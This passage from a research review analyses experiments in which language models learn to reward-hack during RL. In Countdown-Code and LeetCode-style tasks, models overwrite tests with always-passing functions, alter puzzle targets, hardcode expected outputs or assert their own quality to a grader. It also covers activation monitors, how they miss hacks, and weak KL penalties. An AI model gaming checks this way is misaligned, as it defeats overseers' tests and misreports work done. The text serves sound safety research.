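3. **From step 25.** The model went back to replacing the tests, but its new versions reported success without checking anything. This hack dominated the rest of the run.

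The first phase, which Wu and Tang call failed hacking, may not have been an attempt to hack. In their example from Llama, the model's tests contain three correct expected answers and reject a wrong solution. In the example from Phi, one expected answer is wrong, which could be an ordinary mistake. Programmers often write a few tests next to their code, and a model trained on such code may do the same.

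A stricter definition of hacking doesn't always separate cheats from honest but incomplete tests. In the *SimHack* experiments, Deng and colleagues called a test function harmful if it accepts a placeholder solution, rejects a correct one, or checks less than the real tests do. A function with only three honest examples would also count as harmful, because it checks less than a full set of tests. Training may therefore have turned a harmless habit into a cheat, rather than bringing back a cheat that had failed.

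On either reading, each change of strategy raised the reward, so this case does not contradict the reachability claim. A program that failed its own tests received a reward of 0.5. When Wu and Tang trained the models without the loophole, Phi ended up solving 15.2 percent of the test problems and Llama 6.8 percent. At those rates, an honest program that always compiles receives about 0.96 on average for Phi and 0.70 for Llama. A program with empty tests receives 3.5. The models therefore moved from the strategy with the lowest reward to the middle one and then to the highest, much as in Mei and Osband's example with three actions.

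The hack also took over much sooner than in *Steering RL Training*, which used the same learning rate and number of rollouts. Qwen3-4B almost never tried to replace the tests at the start of those runs. Phi and Llama were already writing the test function at the first step, so training only had to change its contents. The exact step numbers probably matter less, because Wu and Tang raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps and the first phase ended at about the same point.

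### Why hacking came back

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest attempts so rarely earned a reward. They first tested this by replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and did not return to hacking during the run. Llama, which still solved fewer problems than Phi, went back to hacking.

In the other test, they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The limit ranged from 50 (about 20 percent of the rollouts in a step) down to 10 (about 4 percent). With lower limits, the honest phase was shorter and hacking returned earlier in both models.

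The two tests complement each other. Easy problems differ from hard ones in many ways besides how often a model solves them, whereas the limit changes only how much training reinforces honest solutions. But the limit is crude, because it discards honest successes while still counting hacks in full. It shows that hacking returns sooner when honest solving gets less reinforcement, which the GRPO formulas already predicted. It can't show how rare honest success has to be in an ordinary run before hacking returns.

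The result for Phi agrees with the finding about easier problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which used the same reward and ten seeds per setting. But the easy problems probably have to continue for the whole run, because hacking started no later when Deng and colleagues put them first.

### Did honest practice improve the hack?

Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase made the later hack more effective, because trying to solve the problems seems to have refined the models' understanding of what counts as a passable output. If they are right, honest training on a hard task can make a model better at cheating.

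The data give this suggestion little support. The main evidence for it is that the better hack came after the honest phase. The experiment with the limit is evidence against it, because hacking returned sooner under a lower limit, which left less time for honest practice. Writing a test that checks nothing also takes no programming skill.

Selection is a simpler explanation. The models wrote many test functions, and a few presumably checked nothing. Those earned full reward whatever the solution was, so training made them more common, as in the earlier LeetCode runs. Setting the limit to zero would test Wu and Tang's suggestion more cleanly, because training would then not reinforce correct solutions at all. If the empty tests still became dominant at the same point in training, that would show that honest practice was not necessary.

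### What remained of honest solving

At the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9 percent of the test problems when it could overwrite the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9 percent. Wu and Tang then closed the loophole and measured the share of problems each model could still solve. They used LeetCode and two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, which the models had not trained on.

| Model | Loophole during training | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
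|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | No | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi | Yes | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama | No | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama | Yes | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |

The models nearly stopped solving problems honestly where the hack had earned reward, but they kept most of their programming ability on other problems. This counts against the persistence claim, which covers a model's behavior as well as its abilities. A developer who tested the finished models only on MBPP would have seen a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points and might not have looked further.

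The models went back to replacing the tests within about 15 steps, which suggests that training had made the behaviour less common during the honest phase without removing it. Training can reinforce only what a model still produces, so the models must have kept writing test functions in at least a few rollouts between steps 10 and 25, or started again by chance.

### Concepts that stayed in place

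Wu and Tang also looked for changes inside the models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can find a direction in that space that stands for a concept by averaging the activations for sentences that express the concept and subtracting the average for similar sentences that don't.

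Wu and Tang found directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" using 60 pairs of sentences for each concept. None of the pairs were about programming. In one shortcut pair, a worker whose employer counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. Each direction correctly sorted all 20 additional pairs that Wu and Tang had set aside for its concept.

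They then repeated the procedure on models that had trained with and without the loophole. The new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those of the starting model, which means they differed by at most about 8 degrees. Training had hardly changed the directions, even in models that now cheated on most problems.

The shortcut score, which measures how far the models' activations lay along the shortcut direction during the coding task, rose together with the hacking rate and stayed flat in runs without the loophole. The deception score rose only a little, and its values for hacks and other rollouts overlapped a lot. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama.

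Wu and Tang conclude that these models represented the hack mainly as an opportunistic shortcut rather than as deliberate deception. That is plausible, but their choice of example sentences may have contributed to this result. Their published shortcut examples are all about gaming some measure of success, which almost describes the hack itself. Several of the deception examples are about hiding one's true intentions, which a small model writing an empty test may not be doing at all.

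Subtracting reward from rollouts with high shortcut scores, or scaling it down, also reduced hacking. The better version cut the final hacking rate from 99.9 to 24.9 percent in Phi and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in Llama. These reductions are not good evidence that the score identifies hacks, because Wu and Tang describe reading it at the last token of the prompt. All attempts at the same problem are still identical at that point, so it's unclear how the score could separate the hacks from the rest.

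### How far the stability extends

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar result for Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from each stage of training. The evaluation-awareness directions of the three post-trained versions had a similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, but their similarity with the pretrained direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Wu and Tang started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their finding doesn't show that concepts stay fixed from pretraining onward.

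Other directions can move during reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that a third party had trained further with GRPO. The direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions had an average similarity of only about 0.45 between the two models, although each model's own direction still separated the two almost perfectly. This is one very small model, but the result shows that a model can keep a distinction while representing it differently. A monitor built on the old direction might fail without any sign in the model's behaviour.

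A high cosine similarity can also hide changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the similarity between models' raw activations stayed above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning. When the researchers translated the same activations into a larger set of sparse features, only a few of which are active at once, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

### Updates that changed direction

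Researchers can also study training by subtracting a model's starting weights from its current ones and splitting the difference into components, ordered by size. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the largest component alone recovered about 99 percent of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. That component also tended to move along a nearly straight line during training.

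In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether hacking disturbs this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, with and without a loophole, and compared the direction of the largest component at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run. Similarity sometimes fell below 0.1 in the hacking run's least stable layers.

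This is compatible with Wu and Tang's finding that the concept directions barely moved, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model's weights form an arrow 100 units long, and training adds a change of length 1 at a right angle to it. If that change points east at step 20 and north at step 80, the two changes have a similarity of 0, while the two complete sets of weights have a similarity of 0.9999. Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes the weights 10 to 100 times less than supervised fine-tuning does, so a large change in the update's direction can leave most of the network almost unchanged.

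A small change may still be enough to alter when the model uses a concept. Training can connect programming problems to an existing shortcut concept without changing how the model represents shortcuts. This fits the persona selection model's premise that training reuses what pretraining built. Nobody has measured both quantities in the same run, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

It's also unclear whether the drift helps to cause hacking. In the ordinary run with the loophole, reward was already near its ceiling after about 50 steps, so a comparison of steps 20 and 80 may only reflect the model's switch in strategy between them. An experiment by Deng, Huang and colleagues provides better evidence. They restricted the updates to directions estimated from a short period of clean supervised training. When they allowed only one direction, hacking did not take over within 400 steps, and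 the model's best score on the real task was slightly higher than in the unrestricted run. They describe the work as preliminary, and the method requires clean examples to begin with.

### What an inspection at step 20 would miss

In Phi and Llama, the hack began to take over a few steps after step 20. A developer who tested either model at step 5 and again at step 20 would have seen fewer replaced tests and more honest attempts, and would naturally have concluded that training was correcting the problem. Finding the shortcut concept at step 20 would not have helped either, because it had been there all along and was just as present in models that never hacked.

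Tracking the shortcut score throughout training would be more useful, but Wu and Tang found that it rises with hacking and not clearly before it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations can often reveal a hack while the model's text still looks harmless. Monitoring them may catch a hack early in a response, but it can't catch one the model hasn't started to use.

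Signs of cheating may appear earlier within a single long attempt. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for "this task is going badly" from stories that contained no cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, and it distinguished runs that ended in cheating from honest failures about five turns ahead. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of this direction cut cheating from 97 to 39 percent.

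The parallel with scarce honest reward is suggestive, but these models were not being trained, so their weights did not change. The signal also does not reliably detect cheating. About 73 percent of the runs without cheating reached the level typical of cheating at some point, and in GPT-OSS-20B the signal did not distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

The most informative number at step 20 may have been the share of problems the model was solving. If that share is low and hardly rising, honest solutions earn little reward compared with any loophole the model finds, even one the developer doesn't know about.

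## Countdown-Code: how earlier training data decides which hack appears

Phi and Llama wrote their own test functions from the first step of reinforcement learning, while Qwen3-4B almost never did. Habits like that must come from earlier training, but developers rarely publish enough about it for others to trace them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models on examples with a known number of cheats, then gave each model the same reinforcement learning.

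### A puzzle and its checker

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Khalifa and colleagues presented it as two short Python files. One lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The model is meant to fill in the blank, but it returns both files, so it can also change anything else in them.

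During training, the model earns a proxy reward of 1 if its answer passes the checker it returned. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, and Khalifa and colleagues used it only for measurement. A hack is a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Computing the true reward takes only simple arithmetic, so they could count hacks exactly, without a detector that might miss some.

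In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target is 57. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10, but two of the trained models failed to find it. One changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The other left the answer empty and replaced the checker with a function that always returns True.

### A few cheats among thousands of examples

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models from the Qwen and Llama families by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could have used the same loophole.

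The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. They had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write about 16,000 solutions. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. They kept only the solutions that earned the proxy reward, a common way to filter such data. About 187 of the remaining 15,599 solutions (1.2 percent) were hacks. This kind of filter can't remove hacks, because they earn the proxy reward by definition. It also slightly raises their share of the data by discarding honest failures.

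After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several that had resisted before began to exploit the proxy reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of 96.3 percent in the final evaluation. Its true reward fell as hacking spread, so the model was abandoning an ability it had been using, which is further evidence against the persistence claim. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

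Fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions changes a model in many ways, so something other than the hacks in the data might have caused the model to hack. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by removing those hacks and repeating the rest of the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other countermeasure they tried. They report this control for only one model, but it is the paper's best evidence that a small number of examples caused the hacking.

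Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B. The fine-tuned model hacked in 4.7 percent of rollouts, about four times the share of hacks in the examples. A likely reason is that o4-mini cheated when it was stuck, and a weaker model gets stuck more often. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one hack. Hacking generally takes off sooner when its starting probability is higher, so its quick rise here isn't surprising.

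### How much contamination it takes

Some models may have resisted because they saw too few hacks. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks, and used them to fine-tune three small models before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Eventual hacking rate with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
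| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45 to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45 to 52% |

Hacking rose most slowly in the 5 percent condition for all three models. It also peaked lowest in that condition for the two Qwen models, but for Llama-3.2-3B the amount of contamination affected only the timing.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the proportion of hacks. Their test alone can't establish this, because in a set of fixed size the number of hacks rises with the proportion. In the main experiment, however, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on about 187 hacks and stayed below 20 percent, whereas 100 hacks in the smaller set were enough to bring it to about 80 percent. The proportion therefore seems to matter more than the number, at least for this model. The larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which probably made the model better at solving the puzzle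 honestly and so reduced the advantage of hacking.

Qwen2.5-3B shows that contaminated fine-tuning data does not always increase hacking. Without fine-tuning, the model ended up hacking about 60 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on examples, 95 percent of which were honest, it levelled off at about 19 percent. Starting from a model fine-tuned on some cheating can be safer than starting from the original model if the fine-tuning also makes honest solutions more common.

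### The checker or the puzzle

Earlier data also influenced which hack became dominant. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the checker in every hack it produced when the researchers always took its most probable output. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in every hack and also changed the numbers in about 7 percent of them. It never changed the checker.

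These are different models, so the examples might not explain the contrast. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide most of the missing comparison in *Right in the Right Way*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions from o4-mini, 10 percent of which were hacks, and then trained it on the same kind of puzzle. This time the model rewrote the checker, and its hacking rate exceeded 96 percent. They calculated that rate by running the model's answer file against the original checker, which would not have counted a changed target as a hack, so almost all of the hacks they counted must have been changes to the checker.

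The same model thus tampered with the puzzle in one laboratory and the checker in another, after different fine-tuning. The two groups' training settings may also have differed. Khalifa and colleagues' small Qwen model had the same proportion of hacks in its examples but hacked only about half the time, so hacking rates clearly depend on more than that proportion.

Measurements by Ward and colleagues suggest how one kind of hack comes to dominate. After fine-tuning, their model replaced the checker with a trivial one in 2.0 percent of rollouts, removed the rule about using each number once in 1.6 percent, and substituted an easier puzzle in 0.8 percent. Reinforcement learning then made replacing the checker the dominant hack.

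Part of the explanation is arithmetic. By Mei and Osband's rule for how fast a strategy's logit moves, if two hacks have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the same advantage A, the gap between their logits grows at a rate of

η(p₁ − p₂)A.

The more common hack therefore becomes even more common, although both earn the same reward. But a lead of 2.0 to 1.6 percent is small, and a trivial checker also has the advantage of working on every puzzle. A model that instead removes the rule about reusing numbers still has to find an expression that reaches the target.

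The most common strategy at the start of reinforcement learning doesn't always become dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics datasets whose solutions had distinct formats, then rewarded correct answers. One model initially used format A for 62 percent of its answers and format B for 28 percent, but B soon became dominant during reinforcement learning. When the researchers doubled the amount of format A in pretraining, the new model's initial answers looked similar, but A became dominant and the model ended up less accurate. Neither format is a cheat, but the experiment shows that pretraining data can determine the outcome of reinforcement learning without visibly changing the model's initial behaviour.

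Pretraining can also affect whether a new strategy appears at all. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studied a task in which a model rewrites strings of symbols. Whether reinforcement learning developed valid shortcuts depended on whether pretraining had already organised the individual steps into longer procedures.

How a model learns from its examples can also matter. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared models for science questions that a language model grades against a list of criteria. Some models learned to copy complete responses from a stronger model that could see the criteria. Others wrote their own responses and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged responses that made claims about their own quality,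 such as an assurance that they met the criteria. It flagged 75.2 percent of responses from the models that had learned by copying and 1.7 percent from the others. When the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims in the flagged responses, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the copying models and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the others.

A model can also carry cheating over to tasks where the original trick is less useful. After training on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38 percent of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3 percent before. Khalifa and colleagues found that it typically wrote the expected outputs into its program. They identified these cheats using another language model, whose agreement with human reviewers was good but not perfect. Still, the model appears to have learned something broader from the examples than how to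 overwrite one function.

### Models that would not learn to hack

Some attempts to produce reward hacking on purpose have failed, including one described in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole and included hints that made each loophole possible to find. It then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt told the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

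Qwen 3 models can learn reward hacking. Qwen3-4B learned it in every run without a countermeasure in *Steering RL Training*, and Qwen3-8B learned it on the puzzle after seeing o4-mini's hacks. One difference from EleutherAI's setup is that the LeetCode problems all had the same loophole, so each success made the same trick more likely on every other problem. Each of EleutherAI's loopholes appeared in fewer than 30 problems on average, so a model that discovered one had few chances to use it again, unless it generalised from one kind of hack to another.

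EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models generalise poorly in this way. To check, it fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on 13 other kinds. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, became about equally able to exploit the new loopholes, but only GPT-OSS-20B became much more inclined to do so unasked. When told to look for hacks, each model exploited about 35 percent of the new loopholes. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25 percent and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5 percent.

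This fits the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, which did not hack the puzzle after training on the same 187 hacks as the others. The effect of the examples depends on the model's earlier training. The difference between model families isn't absolute, though. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the UK AI Security Institute got consistent hacking from both GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. Llama-3.2-3B mostly did not hack at 1.2 percent contamination, but did at 5 percent.

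### A sudden shift that depends on history

Hebbar and Hubinger suggested that a late, sudden transition might erase the effects of a model's earlier training. In Countdown-Code, earlier training determines whether the transition happens, how soon, and which strategy takes over. A sudden shift is therefore not in itself evidence of low path dependence.

With the same puzzles and the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned during reinforcement learning to solve them honestly from one starting point and to cheat from another. Examining that stage alone would not explain the difference. Over training as a whole, though, this can fairly be called dependence on data rather than on the path, since the models that hacked had seen examples that the others hadn't. A strict test of path dependence would give two models the same examples in a different order, perhaps with the hacks after reinforcement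 learning instead of before it, but Khalifa and colleagues did not run one.

These results support the reachability claim. Ward and colleagues could observe the eventual hack in their model before reinforcement learning began, and removing the hacks from the examples kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct honest. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a strategy that was already available and already earned reward.

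The claim is much less reassuring when developers don't know which strategies are available. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen examples from the 15,599 would have had about a 30 percent chance of seeing no hacks. The developers of most models also have no equivalent of the true reward that would let them check every example with little effort.

Keeping the model close to its starting point doesn't help much either. Damani and colleagues tried this with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned version. Hacking stayed above 96 percent at every strength they tested, because the penalty is small compared with the reward the model can gain by hacking. If the fine-tuned model hacks with probability q, and training produces a model that always hacks but otherwise writes its hacks as before, the KL divergence between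 the two is ln(1/q). For q = 5 percent, that is about 3, so the strongest penalty tested, with a coefficient of 0.01, lowers the reward by about 0.03. For q = 0.1 percent, it lowers the reward by only about 0.07. Damani and colleagues' model solved about 20 percent of the puzzles honestly at the start, so always hacking could raise its reward by about 0.8.

Sampling the model before reinforcement learning might reveal the hack, but early examples can be hard to recognise. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on hacks and tested saved versions on kinds of loophole it had not trained on. The earliest version exploited them in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. In a slightly later version, 35 of 56 hacks had reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model was apparently trying to solve the problem and triggered the loophole by chance. Later still,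 when hacking was common, only 17 percent of hacks lacked such words. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but a reviewer who searched the early attempts for signs of intent would have dismissed most of the hacks as accidents.

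## Manufactoria puzzles: a strategy the starting model was never seen to produce

In Countdown-Code, anyone who sampled the fine-tuned model a few hundred times could have seen the kind of hack that later became dominant. A harder test of the reachability claim is a case where training ends in a strategy that the starting model did not produce in thousands of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model such a strategy.

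### Sharpening or discovery

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods do not expand a model's reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

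A small example shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time, and training raises the first to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average success with one attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts, the average chance of at least one success falls from 99.9 to 50 percent.

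Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training sharpens abilities the model already has. They checked some of the rarest correct answers by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also argued that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the starting models, but they tested this on only two problems.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) restates the sceptical view that, without outside help in exploring, training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the starting model contains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new, longer chains of reasoning by improving at sub-tasks it can already solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on a trillion-parameter model, found some support for both views.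 The model's pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept climbing. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), learning hard problems can extend a model's range, but the model may forget easier ones, which hides the gain in its average score.

### An invented puzzle language

Mixed collections of problems make it hard to tell a new ability from a rare old one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cleaner test called DELTA, a set of programming problems generated from templates. The main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. The factory can remove the front square and route the robot according to that square's colour, or paint a new square at the end of the tape.

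Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the game and wrote new puzzles for it. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, so no model had seen a solution in this language. The ideas behind the solutions are more familiar, because a factory that only removes squares is a finite state machine, a standard topic in computer science. In a published example, the starting model wrote that it would build one.

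In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each (0 percent pass@128).

The starting model's published attempt at BRRR was close to correct. The factory moved forward one state for each matching colour but rejected the robot at the first mismatch, so it could accept only tapes that began with BRRR. After training, the model's factory returned to the correct earlier state after a mismatch and continued checking the tape.

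### Three ways to reward the same puzzles

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. The outcome depended on which reward they used.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
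| Share of tests passed at first, then all or nothing | Under 1 percent complete solutions for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100 percent |

The BRRR puzzle shows why partial credit helps. Of the 128 possible tapes of seven red or blue squares, 32 contain BRRR. A factory that rejects every robot sorts 96 tapes correctly. A factory that follows the starting model's plan sorts 104 correctly, and its design has four mistakes, one for each state in which it rejects a mismatch instead of going back.

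| Mistakes corrected, in order of state | Tapes sorted correctly | Partial credit | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One | 111 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Two | 122 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Three | 127 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Four | 128 | 1 | 1 |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the first three corrections receive no reward without the fourth, much like an incomplete set of bits in sparse parity. Partial credit rewards each correction, regardless of order.

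The example also suggests why partial credit alone stops working. The last correction adds less than 0.01 to the reward, which is easily lost among other differences between attempts. With all-or-nothing reward, the same correction adds a full point. The exact proportions depend on the tests, and the tests Sun and colleagues used may be quite different.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, after the late jump in accuracy on modular arithmetic. The two cases are alike mostly in the shape of the curve, because here the model had no successful old strategy to displace. They did not look for hidden progress inside the model during the 450 steps. But the model did produce some complete solutions in that period. Even a rate of 0.5 percent means about four per step, and a rare strategy that is always rewarded is expected to spread slowly and then very fast, as in the earlier calculation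 with two strategies.

### What 128 failures can rule out

If Sun and colleagues drew 128 samples for each of the 100 test puzzles, all 12,800 attempts failed. At a success rate of r, the chance of that is (1 − r)¹²⁸⁰⁰, which is below 5 percent when r is above about 0.023 percent. The average success rate was therefore probably below one in 4,000. For any single puzzle, 128 failures rule out only rates above about 2.3 percent.

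The test drew 12,800 samples, while 450 training steps at 768 rollouts each draw 345,600. A strategy with a probability of one in 10,000 per sample would appear about 35 times in training, yet the test would miss it 28 percent of the time. At one in 100,000, it would still appear three or four times in training, and the test would miss it 88 percent of the time.

The failure of all-or-nothing reward doesn't prove that the starting model's success rate was zero either. At a rate of one in 10,000, the model would produce a complete solution about once every 13 steps. By the earlier calculation for groups of 16, growing from 0.01 to 0.1 percent takes about ten times as long as growing from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a run can contain dozens of successes without visible improvement.

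Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a case where this distinction mattered. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, then tested them on problems that required a sequence of two to four operations. All three models carried out the single operations almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma-3-1B's success rate to 48 percent, averaged over three runs.

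Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. That may be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 test samples would contain no success about 64 percent of the time. So a test score of zero did not show which of the three models was about to learn.

### Where the jump recurs and where it fails

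Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and sudden rise with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the HAS puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also showed it on puzzles where the tape has to match a more complicated pattern. In that run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. This doesn't support the persistence claim, since the model lost its new strategy while training still rewarded it.

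The jump appeared again on a more ordinary programming task, writing code to predict the positions of balls bouncing inside polygons. The starting model already solved some of the basic problems, so Sun and colleagues used all-or-nothing reward throughout. After a plateau, the share of complete solutions jumped to about 70 percent around step 200.

The skills the model learned there transferred unevenly. It solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two features it had trained on only separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate was in single digits on the hard versions of familiar problems. It remained near zero on problems with special starting conditions that make the motion perfectly periodic, which Sun and colleagues think need a different kind of solution.

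Partial credit also failed on one family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the factory has to put a sequence such as BR at the beginning of the tape but can paint only at the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker followed by blue and red, then move squares one by one from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. Just painting BR at the end gives the right result only if the tape is empty or already consists of repeated BRs. Partial credit rose modestly during training and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

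Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the puzzles and the limits of the model. The puzzle's structure may also be part of the reason. Implementing only half of the marker trick earns almost nothing, so even with partial credit, a gap remains between the obvious attempt and the full solution. According to the reachability claim, training can't cross this kind of gap, and in this case it didn't.

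### How new the new strategy was

The HAS result can be read as sharpening. The starting model knew about finite state machines, had the right overall plan for BRRR and made a mistake a student might make. It may have written a correct factory once in many thousands of attempts. On this reading, partial credit made these rare successes common enough for all-or-nothing reward to amplify.

It can also be read as discovery, because a strategy that a model produces less than once in 4,000 attempts is absent for most practical purposes. A developer who had sampled the starting model would have predicted failure, and the first training run would have confirmed it. Qu argues that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities until we specify what the starting model can do. That seems right, and for safety the label matters less than whether developers could have predicted the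 strategy.

The reachability claim holds on either reading, since training reached the strategy through rewarded steps. But it is less reassuring, because the strategies training can reach this way include some that thousands of samples from the starting model may not reveal.

Defenders of the path-dependence argument can fairly answer that the designers guided the model to the new strategy. Sun and colleagues knew what a correct factory should do, wrote tests for it, and changed the reward when the first one failed. Nobody would deliberately do this for a strategy they didn't want. But this answer is much weaker if ordinary training provides similar guidance by accident.

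### Bridges that nobody designed

Training on a mix of easy and hard problems is probably the most common way to get past zero reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, had a model find the path to a given endpoint in a maze-like task with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, and four training methods didn't help. Two were supposed to reward good intermediate steps, but they judged a step by whether attempts continuing from it succeeded. In the basic version none did, so there was nothing to reward.

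Adding an equal number of mazes with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Mazes with only two branches, or with branches of two nodes, were too easy to help when added alone. The model learned to check two branches and stop, or to look up the answer. But when Prakash and Buvanesh added all three kinds of easier maze together, without choosing between them, the model learned the hard task. A model trained only on the five-by-five mazes already solved about 65 percent of the hard ones.

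Huang and colleagues also used multiplication to test their theory about gradually increasing difficulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers scored zero for 1,000 steps. Training on a mixture of lengths that rose in small increments avoided this kind of stall, but when the gaps between lengths were large, the model never learned the longest.

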